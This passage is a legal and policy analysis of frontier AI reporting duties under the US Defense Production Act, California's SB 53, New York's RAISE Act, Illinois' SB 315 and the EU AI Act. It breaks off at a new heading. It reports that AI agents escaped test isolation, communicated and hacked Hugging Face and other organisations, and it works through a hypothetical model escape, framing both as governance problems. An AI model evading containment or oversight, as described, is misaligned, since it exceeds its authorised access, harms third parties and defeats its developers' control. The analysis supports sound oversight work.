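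Supporters could add that the duty was only to provide information. Companies needed no licence, and the survey section gave the government no power to delay a release. That is a good reply to the charge that the government had taken control of AI development, but it doesn't settle whether the Act authorised every question. The legal case was strong for the January 2024 survey and for reports on clusters and the security of weights. It was weaker for open-ended quarterly questions about safety, particularly where Commerce justified them by the need to prepare for adversaries, since the same reasoning would cover almost any dangerous technology. No court decided the matter before the order ended.

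### Why the duty ended

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Donald Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The change of president directly caused the reporting requirement to fail, because the requirement rested on an executive order that a later president could revoke alone.

This was easier because there was no final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as not finalised. If Commerce had finalised it, the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court could review. Companies would still have had to report in the meantime, although officials could have declined to enforce the duty. The rule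 cited Order 14110 as part of its authority, but also the Act itself and an older delegation of the president's powers, neither of which depended on that order.

But a final rule might not have lasted long either. Commerce took more than ten months to publish its proposal, and the comment period closed only 101 days before Trump took office. Congress can overturn a recently completed rule by simple majority if the president agrees, and a rule completed in the last months of 2024 would have been recent enough. The deadline for avoiding that risk had already passed when Commerce proposed the rule.

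The reporting duty ended although no court struck it down and the survey section is still in the Code. The legal basis did limit what the duty could achieve. If a company had reported in 2024 that its model gave real help with biological weapons, the survey section would not have allowed Commerce to stop the release. Biden could use the Act without asking Congress, so his successor could end the duty the same way. If a statute had itself required developers to report, repealing it would have taken another statute.

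### The Act in 2025 and 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025. During the lapse, agencies could not award new contracts that take priority over a supplier's other orders, the law firm Haynes Boone explained in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. In November 2025 Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence authorisation law then extended it to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026).

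The latest extension is shorter and runs to December 11, 2026, under the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September, after votes of 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House. In April, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a separate bill that would renew the Act until 2031, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The next defence authorisation bill, which could also carry a renewal, had stalled in the Senate by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). In early December the White House budget office was preparing for another stopgap until March 31, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

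The power to demand information may outlast the rest of the Act, because the survey section applies while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards. If the Act expired on December 11, 2026, officials could still claim the power until December 2028. A company could argue that the section allows only what is needed to administer the Act, and that little would be left to administer. While the Act is in force, Commerce could send developers a new survey without new legislation. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary oversight, and its 2026 order on advanced models, Order 14409, does not impose licensing or mandatory clearance before release.

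The Act also contains stronger powers, including one that lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. In February 2026, news outlets reported that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models. The survey power would be of little use in carrying out such a threat, which concerns what a developer must supply to the government. An order to accept a contract would intrude much more on a company than a demand for test results, and it could require the company to relax restrictions that it regards as safeguards.

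The House committee's bill would limit the contract power to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president can currently use the power when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. The material must also be scarce and essential, and the government must be unable to obtain it otherwise without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The new limit might restrain him less than it appears to, because he declares national emergencies himself.

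## California, New York and Illinois: compulsory safety reports to state authorities

California enacted a similar duty eight months after the federal reporting duty ended. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the third such state law. The New York and Illinois laws start in January 2027, so in December 2026 only California's is in force.

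California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). SB 53 was meant to carry out that advice. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

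The lighter approach met little resistance. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, a reporter said in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called the strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws could set a national standard before Congress acts, although Congress could still override them.

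### What the three laws require

The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's reporting rules come from the New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and its definitions and penalties come from the Assembly's version of the amending bill, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

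| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of reasonable belief | Report within 72 hours of reasonable belief |
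| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
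| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from public records requests | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits a year later |

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and face no fine under any of the three laws.

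Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property damage above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

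The company writes its own framework, and the state can fine the company for not following it. This makes a voluntary promise binding, which should give competitors some of the assurance they need to hold back themselves. But a company that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it could apparently drop an inconvenient safeguard on the day of a release and disclose the change a month later. Developers also have a reason to write vague frameworks, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

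*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) stresses that all three states use the same template. This fits the texts better than Levi and colleagues' description of an emerging patchwork of state laws. Whole paragraphs are identical, and a developer that meets the shortest deadline meets all of them. Each state may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to mandate audits, and New York requires copies of the federal reports.

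### One incident under the three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer is using an unreleased model to write software in its offices in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, its engineers discover that copies of the model have left their test environment and broken into other organisations' computers. As far as anyone knows, nobody is hurt.

The company has lost control of its model, but it doesn't have to report this to any of the three states. Loss of control or theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without death or injury, the company must report only if the damage is on the scale of a catastrophe or if the model deceived the company to get around its controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. In this example, the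 model found an open connection and used it without deceiving anyone.

An employee could still tell the states about it on Monday. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has no such protection of its own. An engineer who reports a danger would have to be fairly confident that it is that serious.

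At 3 p.m. on Tuesday, 30 hours after the discovery, a hospital tells the company that the intrusion has shut down part of its network and that a patient was injured because treatment came late. The event is now a critical safety incident in all three states. Other patients are still in danger, so the company has until 3 p.m. on Wednesday to alert an appropriate authority. That authority could be the police or a public safety agency, so the offices that handle AI reports might not be told that day.

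The New York and Illinois reports are due by 3 p.m. on Friday. They must give the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. A few honest paragraphs would be enough, and the company doesn't have to attach the model's activity logs, its earlier test results or a plan to prevent a recurrence.

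California's deadline is March 22, twelve days after the other two. The company would probably send all three states the same text on Friday, but it doesn't have to. It might be unsure whether the network failure caused the injury. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period starts when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California it starts when the company discovers the incident, and a lawyer could argue that the company hasn't discovered an incident until it has established the cause.

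More information would arrive over the following months. If the company reports every three months, its next summary of risks from internal use would be due by early June. That summary should cover any new assessment the company has made. The annual auditor in Illinois would check whether the company had followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents. By January 2029, all three states must produce a report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents they have reviewed.

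That report would be the first notice competitors could expect under these laws, almost ten months after the break-in. The three laws compel disclosure to the regulator but not sharing between developers. Neither the company nor the states would have to warn competitors whose models could escape in the same way.

California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may send it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies. New York's office could do much the same, and could also write rules requiring more information after an incident. In Illinois the attorney general would have received the report directly. If the company had reported late, lied or ignored its own framework, the three attorneys general could sue it for penalties, which would total at most $3 million for a single first violation in each state. None of the three laws would let an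 official order the company to switch the model off, hand over its logs or admit an inspector. A prosecutor could still investigate the break-in as a computer crime, but only with powers that predate these laws.

### Filing requirements and audits

New York and Illinois have a rule that looks like a licence. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has copied the rule but requires renewal every year instead of every two years.

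The statement, which California doesn't require, mostly lists names, addresses, major owners and people to contact. The office can ask for more, but the section describes no safety test that a developer must pass and no ground for refusing a filing. A company that ignored the rule would face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus its unpaid share of the costs. The EPA, by contrast, can take a pesticide off the market when its maker fails to provide data.

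The Illinois audit is more demanding. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. The audit report must describe any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

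The law firm Akerman compares this to securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Illinois would learn whether a developer follows its framework, but the auditor isn't asked to judge whether the framework is any good, so a company that carefully follows low standards should pass. The auditor's duty covers the section on frameworks and transparency but not the separate section on incidents, so the auditor might never check whether the company reported everything it should have. The agency and the attorney general can ask for the audit report, but the company may redact trade secrets and security details from their copy too, so in that respect the private auditor, whom the company chooses and pays, has better access than the state.

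A good reason to start with laws this limited is that officials can learn the subject from the reports before they have to make decisions about it. But if a report revealed a danger, the state would have no power to stop the release, just as the Commerce Department would have had none in 2024.

### California's first year

SB 53 exempts individual incident reports from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of them until January 2027, and the summaries will leave out which company reported what.

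*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest assessment of SB 53. It describes the law as a way to collect evidence before making heavier rules. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. The study calls the law a "critical first step" but lists basic choices California faces in carrying it out, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. It concludes that California needs better means of evaluating models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

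Verification is the weaker part of the arrangement. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report violations, and officials can compare a company's framework with what it publishes about each model. But the law gives officials no right to inspect and provides no auditor, so for now California depends mostly on companies to report honestly or on employees to come forward when they don't. Akerman found that neither California nor New York yet has a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework.

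Checking a frontier developer's claims also takes specialists, and the companies want to hire the same people. One contributor to the Carnegie study has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped to write the 2025 report behind SB 53, has gone to Anthropic, and one of the study's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Three moves are too few to establish a wider pattern, but they show that the state is competing with AI developers for staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their programmes, which should help the two states to hire, but SB 53 sets no such fee.

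An incident in July 2026 showed how much the definitions leave out. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased internal model, with the usual safeguards off. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) recounts that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

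It is doubtful that SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. There was no known injury, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. That clause has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this evaluation tested hacking. California would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that exploit an opening nobody was watching may not have deceived anyone. OpenAI published its own account of the attack, but a company that preferred silence would have had a respectable legal argument for it. New York and Illinois have copied the same definition. Dropping the requirement that loss of control cause bodily injury would close most of the gap, but would also produce more reports about minor failures.

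### Passing reports from one state to another

The other 47 states have no comparable law, so their officials would have to learn about an incident from one of these three. Sharing reports would also help the three states check on companies. If a developer told New York in October that its internal model had evaded monitoring, and told California the same month that it had found no significant risk, only someone who had read both documents would notice the discrepancy.

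Confidentiality is the main obstacle to sharing these reports between states. Each state exempts the reports from its own public records law, but that exemption does not bind officials elsewhere. If New York's office sent an incident report to California, a journalist could request it there. California's exemption covers incident reports submitted to its Office of Emergency Services under SB 53, so a copy from New York may not qualify. If it didn't, California would have to find another exemption or release the report. A developer that expected states to share its reports this way would write as little as possible in them.

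The states also differ in what they may share and with whom. California and Illinois can pass incident reports to their governor and legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The Illinois text capitalizes "State agencies" and fairly clearly means those of Illinois, but California's wording is less clear. New York's office may, at its discretion, send reports to "other governmental entities", which are not limited to those in New York. Only New York's office is expressly permitted to pass on the summaries of risks from internal use. Before sending anything, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security, while New York's office may consider them but does not have to.

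This makes New York the natural place to start. Narayan proposes that the state's AI office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, share the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The plan's main attraction is that it needs no new legislation, since getting dozens of legislatures to agree on a common confidentiality rule could take years.

A secure channel protects a report from hackers in transit, but its protection after it arrives depends on the receiving state's law. The proposal would therefore work best if the confidentiality rules of the platform, which is meant for financial supervision, also cover documents about AI. If they don't, New York could ask each recipient for a written promise of secrecy and refuse to send anything to a state whose records law would override the promise. It could also start with a short warning that leaves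 out the company's name and the technical details. This would be less useful for checking a company's claims but would be enough to tell another state what to look for.

### Whether compelled disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. A developer could argue that these laws force it to publish opinions on a disputed subject. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and a company that thinks the fear is exaggerated must still publish a document about catastrophic risk on its website, organised around categories the legislature chose.

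The states reply that this is factual information about a commercial product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court considered a lawyer who had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. Ohio wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed this requirement because a business has little interest in withholding factual and uncontroversial information about its own services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome. Akerman's comparison with securities law supports the states' argument, since Illinois takes no position on which models are good or bad.

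Later rulings have weakened that reply. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court sided with pregnancy centres that California had ordered to post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. The notices concerned services that the centres did not offer, and the subject was controversial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. Those parts made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation, which the court said required them to give opinions on contested political questions.

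The X Corp. ruling is more worrying for SB 53, because SB 53 also makes companies describe their policies on a subject the state has picked. But a platform's definition of hate speech is a judgement about what other people say, while a developer's framework describes how the company tests and secures something it built. The developer also sets its own risk thresholds and can say openly that it considers a danger remote.

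The objection is stronger against some duties than others. Incident reports are the easiest to defend because they record events, go to an official in confidence and resemble the defect reports that manufacturers of other products have long had to file. Published risk assessments are easier to challenge because they require predictions that the company may not want to make in public. SB 53 provides that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives, so California could lose the public assessments and keep the incident reports.

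Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged a related California law, AB 2013, in federal court. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data, and xAI argues that this compels speech and takes trade secrets. Monsanto made the same trade-secret argument about its pesticide studies. That argument is harder to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish as long as they describe and justify the redactions where they can. A ruling for xAI on compelled speech would threaten the public frameworks and risk summaries much more than the reports that only officials read.

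## The European Union's AI Act: from information requests to market restrictions

The European Union (EU) has powers over AI developers that California, New York and Illinois lack. It can demand access to a model, test it, and tell the developer to take it off the European market. The AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, gives these powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which exercises them through its AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market before August 2, 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission.

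### What developers must report

The Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable and could cause harm across the EU. It presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Officials should therefore learn about the model before customers do.

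Article 55 of the Act, reproduced by ETO AGORA, lists the stricter duties. The developer must red-team and otherwise test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attackers. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition is broader than the one in the American state laws.

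A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025, sets out these duties in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show in other ways that they meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Signatories give the AI Office a Safety and Security Framework, which describes their overall approach to managing risk, and a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The Model Report is normally due by the time of release. Developers don't need the office's approval to release a model, so if the report arrives on release day, officials have no time to act before customers have the model.

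The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must describe the chain of events and look for the root cause, whereas New York and Illinois will accept a short statement.

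Vague frameworks are a problem for the AI Office as well as for California. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

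The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The Code's eighth commitment addresses this gap. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the system works. They must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

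A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. If the panel needs information from a developer for its work, it can ask the Commission to request it.

### From a conversation to a recall

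The table lists the Commission's powers in the order it would normally use them. It is based on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, all in the version in force since July 2026.

| Step | When the Commission may use it | What the developer can expect | What it can fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue (Articles 91–93) | Optional before any of the steps below | A chance to explain itself and offer commitments | Nothing |
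| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | No answer, or an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The information was insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Stated reasons and a deadline for giving access | Refusing access |
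| Request for measures (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate; for risk mitigation, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern | Normally a hearing first | Failing to take the measures |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Necessary and appropriate | Normally a hearing first | Failing to comply |

The highest fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the American state laws cap fines at $3 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models, such as the duty to report incidents, without first making a request.

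When the European Commission evaluates a model, it can demand much more access than a customer has. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to ask for the source code, the model weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It can appoint outside experts but must check their ties to developers, and the developer may object if an expert is not independent.

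Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to remove a model from the market than to demand better safeguards. One clause lets the Commission request measures to enforce the basic duties in Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most dangerous models. To request mitigation measures for those models, the Commission must first evaluate them. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition, although a court would probably still ask why a milder measure was not enough.

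Article 94 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*) gives developers the right to a hearing by applying the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Authorities must explain exactly why they are acting and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case they may act first and hear the developer afterwards. A developer can also end a case by offering, during the structured dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can then make that promise binding.

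The implementing regulation adds a faster power, which lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can use it if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge this power in court. The Act required the Commission to write "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for imposing fines, and a judge could doubt that this included a new way to block a release.

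Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the violation to act. Each formal step restarts this five-year period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

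The Commission also relies on fines to enforce a request to withdraw a model. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion expects to make €1 billion by keeping a model on sale in Europe. A single fine for refusing to withdraw it would be at most €600 million, so the developer would still gain at least €400 million. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which could make a long refusal more expensive, but sets no rate for them. The Commission could presumably fine the developer again if it continued to refuse, and a company that wants to keep doing business in Europe has other reasons to comply.

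### Who may see the information

National authorities can learn a lot about a model. Developers must give them technical documentation on request, according to the European Commission, and report serious incidents to them where appropriate. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat, before it evaluates a model. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply the relevant information within 30 days.

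Article 78 requires all these authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it secret.

The Act gives competitors no similar access. The Commission could probably warn them about a type of weakness without naming the company or explaining how to exploit it, but no article requires this. But if the Commission brings a case, a developer facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file without redactions, including documents from other companies. Those advisers may use what they read only for the case and may not show it to their client. A company that volunteers documents to the Commission also agrees to this access, which is a reason to wait for a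 formal request.

### The first requests and what followed

Before August 2026, the Commission relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that in May OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos Preview. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Mythos Preview directly.

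The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but that can't be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26.

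One set of requests concerned safety and security. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. It also asked how they monitor a model after release. A second set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, Mondaq reports. Borak gives the figure of more than 30 for both subjects together, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. The Commission did not name the recipients, which were in the United States, Europe and Asia and included Chinese companies.

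The documents were titled "Simple request for information", but they were binding. Elsewhere in the Act, companies may ignore a simple request and risk a fine only if they answer falsely. For general-purpose models, Article 91 obliges the developer to answer, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't. All the companies replied, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

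The Commission then turned to that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies by October 9. It found the documents they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. On November 6 it sent more specific questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

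Virkkunen confirmed in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office. California might not have received these reports under its narrower definition. But she said the reports did not give the Commission a full picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. If so, heavier fines for failing to report would not help much, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. The August questions about monitoring address that problem more directly, but they concern models already on the market, whereas the agents escaped during tests.

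In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission therefore took about five months after the Hugging Face attack to get as far as considering a formal case, and there is no public sign that it has used its powers to evaluate a model, request measures or restrict sales.

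This caution is partly deliberate. The Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It may also lack the means to act faster. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, but only a little over 40 work in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In September the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, it may have nowhere safe to store the model weights it has the power to demand. Formal cases would also risk a dispute with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

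### Models used only inside a company abroad

The Act applies to developers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market, which ordinarily means offering it to customers there. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On a narrow reading, the Act therefore does not cover a model used only by a developer's own employees in San Francisco, even if the model poses a serious risk to Europeans.

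The Commission reads the Act more broadly. Its *General FAQ* says that placing a model on the market includes using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A company that used an unreleased model to run a chatbot for European customers would be covered even if it never sold the model. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk. Virkkunen has said the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

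Independent researchers are less certain whether the Act covers AI used only inside a company. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a legal memorandum by the organisation, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The memorandum finds that the Act arguably applies once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU, such as its own staff there, use the system's output. But the Act distinguishes an AI system from the model inside it. The clause on systems mentions both placing them on the market and putting them into service, while the clause on models mentions only placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that lawmakers deliberately excluded internal use of models.

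The summer's incidents may settle part of this. OpenAI's agents, mostly copies of an unreleased model, escaped during a test, which looks like the research that the Act exempts. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Both reported incidents, but that doesn't show that they accept the Commission's reading, because a careful company might report as a precaution.

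The Commission's case is fairly good for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, since Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The case is much weaker for a model that is never sold there. The broad limits on the exemption for internal use come from a recital, an introductory passage that helps judges interpret a law but can't create a duty that its articles lack. Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawing a model from the market would not stop the company's employees from using it. The Commission would have to conduct an evaluation, request mitigation measures, and persuade a court that these can include limits on what a company does in its own offices abroad.

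### Models withheld from Europe

A developer that doesn't want to meet the Act's requirements can keep a model out of Europe. It loses European customers for that model, but can still sell the model elsewhere and use it to build the next one. The Commission could not threaten to remove the model from the European market, because the developer would already be keeping it out.

How well a market restriction protects Europeans depends on the type of risk. If the danger comes from using the model, for instance because it gives bad medical advice, keeping it off the European market protects most Europeans. A restriction does little against a model that can break into computers anywhere, since neither the attacker nor the model has to be in Europe. It may even leave European companies worse off, because criminals abroad could have the model while the companies can't use it to find their own security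 weaknesses. The Commission faced a similar problem in May, when Anthropic let only selected partners use Mythos Preview and European authorities had very little insight into the model.

The Commission keeps some influence over a company that sells other models in Europe, because it can fine the company for violations involving those models, and the fine depends on worldwide turnover. But the powers in Articles 91 to 93 concern a particular model, so a company's presence in Europe doesn't clearly entitle the Commission to inspect everything the company builds. A developer with no European business would have even less reason to cooperate.

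### Several developers at once

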